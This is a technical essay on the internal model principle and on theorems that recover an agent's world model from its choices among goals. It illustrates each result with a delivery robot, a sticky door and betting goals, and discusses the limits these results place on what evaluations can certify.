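Some controllers sense a disturbance directly, and others respond only to the errors it causes. Conant and Ashby's example is a cow, which does both. Nerves in its skin detect cold air and trigger heating before its blood cools, while a centre in its brain reacts if the blood cools anyway. They considered control by error inferior because the controller can act only after an error has occurred. When a disturbance follows a regular pattern, however, an error-driven controller can eventually cancel it completely. The *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham set out in 1976, states what such a controller must contain.

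Suppose the delivery robot has a worn wheel that pulls it $d = 2$ centimetres to the left every second. Let $y_t$ be its distance from the centre of the corridor and $u_t$ its steering correction, so that

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + d - u_t.$$

If the correction is proportional to the error, $u_t = k y_t$, the robot can settle only where $k y = d$. With $k = 0.5$ it settles 4 centimetres off centre. A larger $k$ reduces this offset, but at $k = 2$ or more the robot swings from side to side without settling, so it can only settle more than 1 centimetre off centre.

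The usual remedy is to add a running total of past errors:

$$u_t = 0.5\,y_t + w_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + 0.1\,y_t.$$

The total $w$ changes whenever the robot is off centre and settles only when $y = 0$ and $w = 2$, where it exactly cancels the pull. The correction then continues even though the error is zero, because the controller generates it internally. On the centre line the total obeys $w_{t+1} = w_t$, which is also the rule for a steady pull, $d_{t+1} = d_t$. In this sense the controller contains a model of the disturbance.

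If the robot works on a ferry that rolls regularly from side to side, the pull follows a different rule,

$$d_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,d_t - d_{t-1},$$

where $\omega$ depends on the period of the roll. A running total can't generate this pattern. The controller needs an internal oscillator with the same period, and feedback then adjusts the oscillator's strength and timing until the error disappears.

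*An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues, 2024) summarises the conditions of Francis and Wonham's result. The result covers linear systems and requires control to be *structurally stable*, roughly meaning that it keeps working after small changes in the system. Without the stability condition, a fixed correction of 2 centimetres would also work. But if the steering motor weakened by a tenth, the fixed correction would cancel only 1.8 centimetres of the pull, whereas the running total would rise to about 2.2 and cancel all of it.

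The example contains both kinds of coupling. The running total settles at 2 for a pull of 2 and at 5 for a pull of 5, so its coupling ratio for the strength of the pull is 1, and the coupling is direct. But the designer chose the oscillator's period, so on a ferry that rolls faster, the robot would keep generating the old rhythm and would never fully cancel the new one.

Wonham later gave an abstract version for systems that need not be linear. The post *The Internal Model Principle* explains its main conditions. The controller must keep the whole system within a set of desired states. While the system is there, the controller's next state must depend only on its own present state. The reasoning is that a controller driven by errors receives no signal when there is no error. Two states of the system count as different only if they eventually affect the controller differently. It follows that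 the states of the controller and those of the system correspond one to one and change in step.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that the condition on the controller's next state is strong. If there is noise and the target allows some margin, the controller has to keep reacting to stay within it, and the theorem no longer applies. They find another of Wonham's assumptions hard to motivate, that when the system is on target, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. Without this assumption, they can show only that the controller models the whole system, including itself.

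Baltieri and colleagues also connect this kind of model with belief. Each state of the controller has a set of world states that could accompany it. When the robot's running total is 2, for example, the set contains only situations in which the pull is 2 centimetres. They prove that these sets change over time as the beliefs of a Bayesian reasoner would, if that reasoner tracked only which states are possible and not how probable they are.

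The robot is an unusual reasoner, though, because it does not use its observations. On the centre line every reading is zero, which its model already implied. The robot continues to match the pull because both follow the same rule, so they no longer need to be directly coupled. They were coupled earlier, while the robot was still off centre and its errors were correcting the total. The abstract theorem describes what holds once that correction is complete.

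### Robots with no evident model

The best-known case against internal models comes from Rodney Brooks's 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", which describes robots built from layers of simple behaviour. The lowest layer steers the robot away from obstacles, the next makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places it can detect. The robots have no central map. Brooks argued that for simple kinds of intelligence explicit models get in the way, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model, looking again whenever it needs to know something.

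His robots are consistent with Conant and Ashby's proof. A robot that always turns left when it detects an obstacle on its right responds deterministically to the state, which is all the theorem requires. But the robots do count against the paper's title and its conclusion about brains. They also show that an agent can cope with a changed building without storing anything about it. If somebody moves a wall, the robot detects it in its new place and has no old map to correct.

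Looking again works only for things the sensors can reach. In the original example, the robot can't see the lock from the mail room, so without any expectations about the lock, it has to spend a minute finding out its state.

Virgo and colleagues also cite Valentino Braitenberg's vehicles and Randall Beer's simulated agents, two examples from artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simple machines and simulations. One of Braitenberg's vehicles has two light sensors, each wired to the wheel on the opposite side, and this wiring alone steers it towards a lamp. Beer used artificial evolution to produce a small network that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. The reader who objected to the entropy criterion also gave the example of a room thermostat, which holds a temperature without modelling or learning anything.

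*Enactivism*, a position in the philosophy of cognitive science, generalises from such cases. As Weinstein and colleagues present it, an animal's brain is complex so that the animal can engage efficiently with its surroundings, not so that it can represent them. An opponent can answer that elaborate representations might make this engagement efficient. Enactivists reply that such representations may be unnecessary, and that an internal structure can resemble the environment without representing it.

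Weinstein and colleagues prove that such a resemblance can arise without anyone aiming for it. They call a robot's internal system *surpriseless* if its state always determines what the sensors will read. If the robot and its environment can also get from any joint state to any other, every internal state can be paired with environment states that give the same readings, and the pairs stay matched whatever the robot does. This second condition matters because a robot that only kept a growing log of its commands would also be surpriseless, since it would never be in the same internal state twice.

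### Models that an observer ascribes

Virgo and colleagues try to keep the idea that every good regulator has a model while accepting the apparent counterexamples. Their agent has internal states, actions and sensor readings, and it and its environment are deterministic. An observer picks a *good set*, the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty *regulating set* that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

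The observer can then read beliefs off the regulating set $R$. When the agent is in state $x$, the belief is that the environment is in one of the states

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}.$$

After the agent acts and receives a reading, a reasoner who started with that belief could work out which environment states were still possible. Since nothing leaves $R$, all of these states belong to the belief that goes with the agent's next state. The beliefs therefore update consistently, although they may discard information, and they always imply that the goal is being met. The converse also holds, so an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having such beliefs.

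It applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief ascribed to it is always that the environment is somewhere in $R$. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs narrow with each clue. They place Braitenberg's and Beer's agents between the two. They also decline to draw Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that a designer should begin by building a model.

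The same task may permit either kind of belief. Suppose the lock never changes during the day, and the robot's goal is that no delivery after the first takes longer than three minutes. A robot that always takes the corridor is a good regulator. It needs only one internal state, and its belief is always "unlocked or locked". A robot that tries the door on its first trip and remembers what it found is also a good regulator, but its belief shrinks to a single possibility.

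Whether an ascribed model can count as coupling depends on what the observer holds fixed. If somebody moves a doorstop to another building, an observer who repeats the procedure there will find a different regulating set and ascribe a different belief. The ascribed belief then fits the new building perfectly, even though the doorstop has not changed. To avoid this, the observer has to decide once what each internal state means and then check whether the agent ends up in a different state in the other building. By that test, the corridor robot has no coupling to the lock, while the robot that remembers has a ratio of 1 because its memory would be correct in either building. Virgo and colleagues would still say that the interpretation belongs partly to the observer, but they also hold that the behavioural patterns that make it possible are real.

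This establishes coupling only to the present state of the lock. The ascribed model also includes the rule that the lock stays the same all day, which the observer took from the environment, not from anything in the robot. If the caretaker began locking up at noon, the robot's memory would still hold "unlocked" in the afternoon, and the robot would drive to a locked door. To find out whether a robot's model also follows the caretaker's habits, an engineer would have to compare robots trained under different caretakers, or watch one robot while the habits changed.

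## Theorems that recover the environment from an agent's choices among goals

Wentworth's theorem applies only to an optimal regulator, and it concerns the regulator's belief about the present state, not the rules for how the state changes. In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved a result about those rules for agents that are competent but need not be optimal. If an agent can pursue enough different goals with a limited failure rate, the transition function of its environment can be recovered from its choices to within a stated error. Richens and colleagues don't accept Conant and Ashby's theorem as evidence for world models.

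### The assumptions and the error bound

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities must stay constant over time. The agent sees the complete state and has a deterministic policy, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. (*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to randomised agents and hidden states.)

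The delivery robot can't see the lock from the mail room, which breaks the assumption that the state is fully visible. Suppose instead that the door has no lock but sticks. Each push opens it with probability 0.7, regardless of earlier pushes, and the robot can always return by the corridor to push again.

A goal in this theorem consists of sub-goals. Each sub-goal names some desired states or actions and a time, which can be now, the next step, or eventually. Sub-goals can form a sequence, and several sequences can be joined by "or". In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *goal depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. If the robot has to be through a door one step after pushing it and the door sticks, that sequence has permanently failed, but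 a sub-goal that only has to be met "eventually" has no deadline.

The agent must achieve every goal up to depth $n$ with a failure rate of at most $\delta$, measured against the best policy. The theorem assumes nothing else about its training, architecture or rationality. Let $p$ be the true probability that an action $a$ in a state $s$ leads to a next state $s'$. For every such transition, the policy determines an estimate $\hat p$ that satisfies

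$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

The left side is the gap between the estimate and the true probability. The limit on this gap gets smaller as the agent manages deeper goals or fails less often. It is loosest, for a given $n$ and $\delta$, when the true probability is one half. For the sticky door, the formula gives these depths:

| Failure rate | Depth that guarantees an error of at most 0.05 | Depth that guarantees an error of at most 0.01 |
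|---|---|---|
| 0 | 169 | 4,201 |
| 0.5 | 337 | 8,401 |
| 0.9 | 1,681 | 42,001 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate world model, provided it does so on long enough goals. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the model's error shrinks faster than the formula suggests, scaling as $O(\delta/\sqrt{n}) + O(1/n)$.

### How a choice between two bets reveals a probability

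The proof gives the agent an either-or goal. Suppose the robot must push the door ten times, returning after each push. Before it starts, it has to show either a green light or a red one. If it shows green, it achieves the goal if the door opens at most $k$ times. If it shows red, the door must open more than $k$ times. (Any two different actions can serve as the signal.)

Once the robot has shown a light, it can't influence how often the door opens. All it can do is complete the ten pushes, so the goal is effectively a bet. The best chance of winning with green is the binomial probability

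$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{r=0}^{k}\binom{N}{r}p^r(1-p)^{N-r},$$

where $X$ is the number of times the door opens, $N = 10$ is the number of pushes and $p = 0.7$ is the probability that a push succeeds.

This simple formula requires the assumptions about the environment. Since the robot can reach the door from anywhere and has no deadline, going back for another push never lowers its chance of success. Because the environment doesn't change, every push has the same probability. And because the policy is deterministic, a single question is enough to find out which bet the robot prefers.

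| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Optimal light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

An optimal robot switches to green at $k^* = 7$, so the algorithm estimates $p$ as $(k^* - 1/2)/N = 0.65$, which is 0.05 below the true value. Any true probability from about 0.65 to 0.74 would produce the same switch, so ten pushes can't determine $p$ more precisely.

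To choose well, the robot must account for $p$ as well as the number of ways to win. Ten pushes can produce 1,024 different orders of openings and failures, of which 848 contain at most six openings and 176 contain more. The robot should still bet on more than six, because those 176 orders are together more likely.

Goal depth counts sub-goals, not pushes. The signal is one sub-goal, and each push adds two more, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. Ten pushes therefore make a goal of depth 21, and $N$ pushes make one of depth $2N+1$. At depth 21, the formula guarantees an error of no more than about 0.14 for an optimal agent. (For the general formula the proof uses $k^*/N$ as its estimate, which happens to be exactly right here.)

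An imperfect robot might switch at the wrong place, but its failure rate limits how wrong it can be. If it bet on red at $k = 7$, its chance of success would be at most 0.38/0.62, or 62 per cent, of the best possible. A robot with a failure rate below 0.38 can't make that mistake, nor the slightly worse one of betting on green at $k = 6$, so it must switch at 7. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

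Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. For each transition, the proof requires the agent to be competent only on the family of bets about that transition, not on every goal of that depth.

Rare events are the hardest to recover. If a push opened the door with a probability below about 0.067, an optimal robot would bet on "at most zero" in ten pushes, just as it would if the door never opened. If the door came off its hinges once in a thousand pushes, an optimal robot's bets would show this only over 693 pushes or more, at a goal depth of at least 1,387. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited skill or foresight need not learn such transitions, which matters if the rare event is dangerous.

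### Agents that look one step ahead

At a depth of 1, the denominator of the formula is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Richens and colleagues prove a separate result for *myopic* agents, whose goals all require reaching a desired state in the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, its policy does not narrow the possible values of any single transition probability.

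The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so any myopic policy is compatible with probabilities of any value between 0 and 1.

A myopic policy may still reveal something about the environment. Suppose the mail room has a second sticky door, and an optimal robot that must get outside in the next step pushes the first one. An engineer can infer that the first door is at least as likely to open as the second, but not whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01. Repeated bets on one door reveal more. Both sides of the bet depend on the same probability, so the engineer can tell from the robot's choice how that probability compares with a fixed number.

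Neither theorem covers the ordinary instruction to reach one distant office eventually, a goal that has a depth of 1 but may take many steps.

### The experiment

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on eleven amounts of random exploration, between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each amount and a different exploration for each agent. Each agent planned with a model it had built from its experience, but the recovery algorithm had access only to the agent's choices.

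The researchers used simpler bets than those in the proof. In the sticky door example, the robot chooses between betting on ten openings in a row and betting on $k$ failures in a row. The probability of ten openings is 0.028, compared with 0.09 for two failures and 0.027 for three, so an optimal robot switches to the openings at $k = 3$. Solving $p^{10} = (1-p)^{2.5}$ gives an estimate of 0.72 for $p$, the probability that the door opens.

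The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error, but most of the improvement came before depth 100. The remaining error was probably in what the agents had learned, which deeper goals can't correct. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so an agent tries each about 100 times in 10,000 random steps and about 20 times in 2,000. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.2, an estimate from 100 tries is wrong by about 0.03 on average, and one from 20 tries by about 0.07. Those figures are close to the errors in the last column for 10,000 and 2,000 steps.

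Agents with more experience also handled deeper goals. Richens and colleagues measured the greatest goal depth at which an agent kept its average failure rate to 0.04, and the error in the recovered world model fell roughly as the inverse square root of that depth.

Every agent had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. Recovery can still work, because a small error in an agent's model can cause a failure rate near 1 on a few goals while barely affecting the estimate recovered from its choices. Suppose a robot believes that the sticky door opens with probability 0.68 and must choose between 100 openings in a row and 33 failures in a row. It chooses the failures. Both outcomes are extremely unlikely, but the openings are nearly 60 times as likely as the failures, so its failure rate on this goal is 0.98. Yet it chooses wrongly only when $k$,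 the number of failures in a row, is between 30 and 33. It switches to the openings at 34, which yields an estimate of 0.68.

The agents in this experiment had explicit models from the start. The results therefore show that the algorithm can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

### Agents trained without a model

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Richens co-wrote, tested *model-free* agents, which learn how valuable each action is instead of what it leads to. The paper criticises the 2025 theorem for requiring competence on a very large number of multi-step goals, about $d n^2 m$ for $n$ states, $m$ actions and goals of depth $d$. In the 20-state environment, that comes to 200,000 goals at depth 100. Developers more often train agents to reach single destinations.

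A model-free agent of the type they studied stores *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent expects after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. Accurate Q-values satisfy the *Bellman equation*,

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P_{ss'}(a)\left[r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)\right],$$

where $g$ is the goal, $r$ is the reward for reaching $s'$, $V$ is the value of continuing from there, and $\gamma$ is the discount for each step of delay. Training normally adjusts $Q$ to fit the environment. Letcher and colleagues hold $Q$ fixed and adjust $P$ until the equation holds as nearly as possible.

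Many models of the environment may fit an agent's Q-values for a single goal. If the robot has only delivered to one office, its Q-values depend on how far each action leaves it from that office, so actions leading to two rooms at the same distance have the same value. Q-values for several offices reflect the distance to each, and together these distances can identify the room, just as distances from several landmarks can fix a position on a map. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment with chance events, exact Q-values for as many goals as there are states are enough to recover the environment for almost any choice of rewards.

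Far fewer goals were enough in practice. Researchers trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach four fingertip positions and then extracted its world model. New policies planned entirely inside that model came close to the best possible performance on goals that training had never rewarded, such as reaching a particular joint velocity. Across networks of different sizes, those that performed better also had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error.

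In another test, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to drive a simulated car to certain positions and another to reach certain speeds. They extracted a model from each agent, and the two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They infer that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the shared error might come from the extraction method, since they used it on both agents.

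This is good evidence that agents can acquire an implicit model without anyone building one in. But unlike the 2025 algorithm, the method requires the agent's Q-values as well as its behaviour, and the results don't cover agents without Q-values.

### Information that an agent may not use

Neither method shows that an agent uses the recovered model to plan. A robot could win every bet about the sticky door by looking up the number 7 in a table. The algorithm would recover $p$ just as well, although the robot never predicts what a push will do. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models* (2025), but the title of the full text uses "contain", which describes the result better.

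They nevertheless conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents and that the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods. The first claim is right if it means that a sufficiently general agent must end up with the information. The second is less convincing, because a developer may choose model-free training for its simplicity or better results, and the simulated arm acquired an accurate model that way. The theorem also leaves Brooks's argument that a robot can use the world as its own model largely unaffected, because his robots don't pursue the kind of long goals the theorem requires.

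### Whether any agent is competent enough

The theorem assumes that one failure rate holds at every depth up to $n$, but small mistakes accumulate. If the delivery robot loses 1 per cent of its remaining chance of success at each sub-goal, perhaps because it occasionally mistakes one door for another, then after 169 sub-goals it retains only 18 per cent of the best possible chance, a failure rate of 0.82. For the sticky door, the formula gives its tightest error bound, 0.11, at a depth of about 100. The bound loosens at greater depths, and by depth 1,000 it no longer usefully limits the error.

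Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a more general objection in *World Models in Pieces*. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, any non-optimal agent of a certain type will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They conclude that real agents are competent in only some parts of their environment, and that it is a mistake to require a guarantee for all goals at once.

Their proof applies to agents whose actions depend only on the present state and the goal, whereas Richens and colleagues allow the policy to depend on the whole history. An agent without memory can't count its pushes unless the state records the count. The objection still matters, because accumulated mistakes would also affect agents with memory.

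The 2025 paper gives a partial answer. Its proof requires the agent to be competent only at bets about the transition in question, so a robot that is very bad at operating the lift could still reveal how often the door opens. The experiment also shows that a low average failure rate can be enough, at least in a small environment with agents that plan consistently from a model.

### Which environment the recovered model describes

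The algorithm's only input is the policy, which determines which light the robot would show, so nobody has to push the door. If the robot, with its weights frozen, moves to a building where the door opens on only two pushes in ten, its policy stays the same and the algorithm again returns 0.65.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the robot is no longer competent. When asked to bet on either more than six openings or at most six, it still chooses more than six, which now has less than a one in a thousand chance of happening. The theorem guarantees a good model of any environment in which the agent meets its competence condition. Success during training therefore supports a conclusion about the agent's model of the training environment, but not yet about its model of the deployment environment.

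An agent's behaviour alone can't show whether its world model matches the environment. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent fails on a set of goals, one can construct an incorrect model of the environment in which the same policy would be competent. For the frozen robot, a model of the old building is one example. Richens and colleagues also point out that if an agent is competent according to its own world model, their algorithm recovers that model with the same error bound, whether or not the model is true. To conclude that the recovered model fits the new building, an engineer needs evidence that the robot succeeds there.

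The result does say something about coupling when competence holds in more than one environment. Suppose the same training method produces an optimal robot in each building. In the building where $p = 0.2$, the robot switches lights at $k = 2$, which gives an estimate of 0.15. The coupling ratio between the two buildings is then

$$\frac{0.15 - 0.65}{0.2 - 0.7} = 1.$$

Ten pushes give coarse estimates, so the ratio won't always be exactly 1. But if a training method reliably produces highly competent agents across a range of buildings, their models must vary with the buildings. Each building shapes its robot's model through training, so this doesn't show that a robot trained in one building could cope with the other. Richens and colleagues argue that domain generalisation requires strictly more knowledge than task generalisation, because it requires a causal model.

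The bets also can't show whether a robot would correct its model while working, because it has to choose a light before its first push, using only what it already knows. A robot that starts with the wrong estimate but keeps a tally would lose many of the bets on its first morning and win them after a few weeks of deliveries. Richens and colleagues expect agents to need some learning of this kind wherever it isn't feasible to learn a good enough model in advance. An engineer could measure this learning by asking the robot about the same bets before and after those weeks and comparing where its choice switches.

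## Extensions to randomised agents, hidden states and uneven skill

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to agents that never randomise, see the complete state, and keep to one failure rate on every goal up to a given depth. Trained agents rarely meet all of these conditions. Many reinforcement learning methods produce randomised policies, most robots can't see everything that matters, and an agent may be reliable on one goal but fail often on another. Three papers from 2026 relax the conditions, but each gives a weaker guarantee.

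### Randomised choices

Suppose the robot at the sticky door ($p = 0.7$) tosses a coin to choose between green (at most $k$ openings in ten pushes) and red (more than $k$), then completes the pushes. Its chance of winning is one half, and the best policy's is at most 1, so its failure rate never exceeds one half. A robot that knows nothing about the door can therefore count as competent at $\delta = 0.5$.

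Below one half, recovery works again, as Santiago Cifuentes proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Let $F$ be the better light's chance of winning. A robot that shows this light no more than half the time wins with probability 1/2 at most, while competence requires at least $(1-\delta)F$. The robot must therefore favour the better light whenever

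$$F > \frac{1}{2(1-\delta)}.$$

At $\delta = 0.4$ the threshold is 0.83. The robot then has to favour red up to $k = 5$ and green from $k = 8$, but it can do as it likes in between, so its preference could switch at 6, 7 or 8. A deterministic robot with the same failure rate could switch only at 7 or 8. For $N$ pushes, which make a goal of depth $2N+1$, the general bound is

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

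To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 for the sticky door at $\delta = 0.4$, this formula requires a goal depth of 769, compared with 281 for a deterministic agent. As $\delta$ approaches one half, $L$ grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

### Simpler bets

These bets are complicated goals because each lists every possible order of openings and failures as an alternative. Cifuentes proves another result that needs only two alternatives per goal, like the bets on unbroken runs of openings or failures in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. If an optimal robot choosing between ten openings in a row and $k$ failures in a row switches its choice at $k = 3$, then $p$ is between 0.698 and 0.755, a narrower range than the original bets gave with ten pushes.

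With these bets, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log N / N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$. But the constants in the proof are large, so for the sticky door the new guarantee becomes tighter than the old one only at nearly 900 pushes. The proof also covers only deterministic agents.

A practical drawback is that both sides of a simple bet may be almost impossible. In the original bets, one of the lights always has at least an even chance of winning, whereas a hundred openings in a row happen about once in $3 \times 10^{15}$ attempts. The robot still has a failure rate on such a goal, but nobody could measure it by watching the robot try.

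### Goals that the robot can't check

Randomising can help an agent that can't see the whole state. Suppose a robot without memory has to turn left at one junction and right at the next to reach its destination, and the two junctions look identical. It will never arrive if it always turns the same way, but it eventually will if it tosses a coin at each junction. Cifuentes therefore extends the theorem to randomised agents first and then to hidden states, where the same error bound holds.

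The bound applies even to a robot whose sensors give the same reading everywhere. If this robot wanders at random, it will eventually reach the door and complete all ten pushes, since the goal has no deadline. Its chance of winning depends only on $p$ and on the light it showed at the start. To choose the light well, it must have information about $p$, although it never finds out whether it has won.

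The robot can't have got this information from its own sensors. Either somebody built it in or a reward signal supplied it during training, so any coupling to the door is indirect.

This result depends on goals that refer to the true state. If goals refer only to observations, and all states look alike, the best policies are the same whatever the transition probabilities are, so an engineer can learn nothing about those probabilities from the policies. Cifuentes leaves open how much an engineer could learn in less extreme cases. He also warns that the theorem might fail if slow success counted for less, because random wandering would no longer be optimal.

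### Average regret

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst case with an average. The argument starts from a single bet. Let $m$ be the distance between one light's chance of winning and 1/2, and let $w$ be the probability that the robot shows the worse light. If the robot then carries out its bet as well as possible, its relative regret is

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

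At $k = 8$, green wins 85 per cent of the time, and a robot with a regret of 0.1 on this bet can show red with a probability of at most 0.12. At $k = 7$, green wins 62 per cent of the time, and the same regret allows a probability of up to 0.26. When the two lights are equally good, the robot can show either one without regret, so the bet provides no information.

Low average regret therefore forces the robot to choose well on most of the lopsided bets. Suppose $\bar\delta$ is the average regret over every transition and every value of $k$. The average error of the recovered probabilities is then at most

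$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}} + \bar\delta\,\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma} + O\!\left(\frac1N\right),$$

where $\gamma$, which can be any number between 0 and 1/2, is the value of $m$ above which a bet counts as lopsided. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the first two terms are $1.73/\sqrt N$ and $1.5\,\bar\delta$.

This condition is more realistic because a few total failures would void the original guarantee but barely change an average. However, more pushes don't shrink the term in $\bar\delta$, and the new guarantee holds only on average. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. A robot could be completely wrong about one of them and add at most 0.0005 to its average regret, even if that combination involves the fire door, where a mistake could be dangerous.

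Even a perfectly recovered transition function doesn't always determine what would have happened under a different action. Nayebi proves this using an example with the same structure as this one. Suppose the robot can push with its left or its right arm, and each opens the door half the time. In one building, a hidden latch resets at random before every push and either lets both arms succeed or blocks both. In another building, the latch lets one arm, chosen at random, succeed and blocks the other. The transition probabilities are the same in both buildings. But after a successful push with the left arm, the right arm would also have worked in the first building and would have failed in the second.

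### Why hidden facts require memory

To handle hidden states, Nayebi defines bets in terms of observations, which avoids the puzzle of the robot that never learns whether it won. A *test* is a fixed series of actions and a possible result, such as driving to the door, pushing it and seeing the hallway beyond. The robot reports whether it expects that result, then carries out the actions, and wins if its report was correct.

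Suppose the robot can't see the original door's lock from the mail room, and the lock rarely changes during the day. One morning the robot finds the door open, and another morning it finds it locked. When it returns to the mail room, its camera shows the same picture on both days, but the next push will succeed with probability 0.9 on the first day and 0.1 on the second.

If the robot's memory is in the same state on both days, it must report "open" with the same probability $q$ on both. It is wrong with probability $1-q$ on the first day and $q$ on the second, so its average probability of error is 1/2 for any $q$. Since $m = 0.4$ on both days, the formula for a single bet gives an average regret of 0.44.

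Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this calculation. Draw pairs of histories that end in the same observation, and draw a test for each pair. Let $A$ be the fraction of draws in which the robot's memory merges the two histories although the test calls for opposite answers, each by a margin of at least $\gamma$. The average regret is then at least

$$A \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

If conflicts like the one over the lock make up a tenth of the draws, a robot that merges the histories every time has an average regret of at least 0.044. A robot with lower average regret must remember something that distinguishes some of those histories. Wentworth's theorem gives a similar result for optimal regulators, and this version adds a lower bound on the regret from each confusion.

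The result is about direct coupling, because the histories consist of what the robot observes while it runs. It also covers changes of regime. For example, an evaluation might include days under a strict caretaker and days under a lenient one, with different right answers to the same test. A robot with low regret must then remember enough to tell the two regimes apart wherever the difference is large. Nayebi likens such a memory to a functional part of emotion, since it can influence behaviour across many tasks, but the theorem requires only that the memory differ between the regimes.

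Simple reports don't reveal how confident the robot is. Suppose a door is permanently locked with probability 0.6 in one building and 0.9 in another, and the first push reveals which. The best report is the same for every possible test in both buildings. To tell them apart, an engineer can offer the robot a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With lotteries at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal robot prefers the bet on "locked" to six of them in the first building and to nine in the second. For $K$ lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

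$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error could still be as large as 0.15. The engineer also cannot distinguish two lock mechanisms that always look the same to the robot, because the recovered predictions are only about observations.

Nayebi contrasts these results with two other 2026 papers that recover models where the state is fully visible: *Affordances enable partial world modeling with LLMs*, by Khetarpal and colleagues, and *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, by Harwood and colleagues.

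### Distinctions that no task tests

The memory theorem does not require the robot to distinguish histories that call for the same answers. If it passed a freshly painted wall on one day and not on another, and no test concerns paint, it can forget the difference without incurring any regret. Nayebi states that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish things its goals never test.

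A test reveals little about an agent's memory if the answer is almost always the same. If the door is open on 99 days in 100, a robot that always reports "open" has an average regret of about 0.01 and needs no memory of the lock. The theorem establishes nothing in such cases, so Nayebi assumes that the evaluation contains enough clear cases in which the answer is yes and enough in which it is no.

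This matters for deployment because the people who write an evaluation decide what it tests. Suppose the caretaker follows a different routine at weekends, but the developers test the robot only from Monday to Friday. They can't infer from a perfect score whether its model includes the weekend routine. The theorem would apply to weekends only if the robot had also shown low regret then.

### Certifying one transition at a time

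An average can hide a serious gap in competence. Lu and colleagues proved that a uniform guarantee over goals of every depth is impossible for imperfect agents without memory. Their proof makes such an agent repeat a goal on which it falls short. They therefore try to establish competence separately for each transition.

In each of their bets, the robot chooses between exactly $r$ openings in $N$ pushes and exactly $r+1$. An optimal robot chooses the smaller number when $p$ is below $(r+1)/(N+1)$ and the larger number when it is above. With ten pushes at the sticky door, it prefers seven openings to both six and eight, which places $p$ between 0.636 and 0.727. The estimate is the midpoint, $7.5/11 \approx 0.68$.

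For a deterministic agent with a failure rate below one half on these bets, the error satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

The table gives the error that each theorem guarantees for the sticky door after 100 pushes.

| Failure rate | Original theorem | Randomised agents | Neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.069 | 0.007 |
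| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 0.2 | 0.051 | 0.081 | 0.078 |
| 0.4 | 0.059 | 0.109 | 0.445 |

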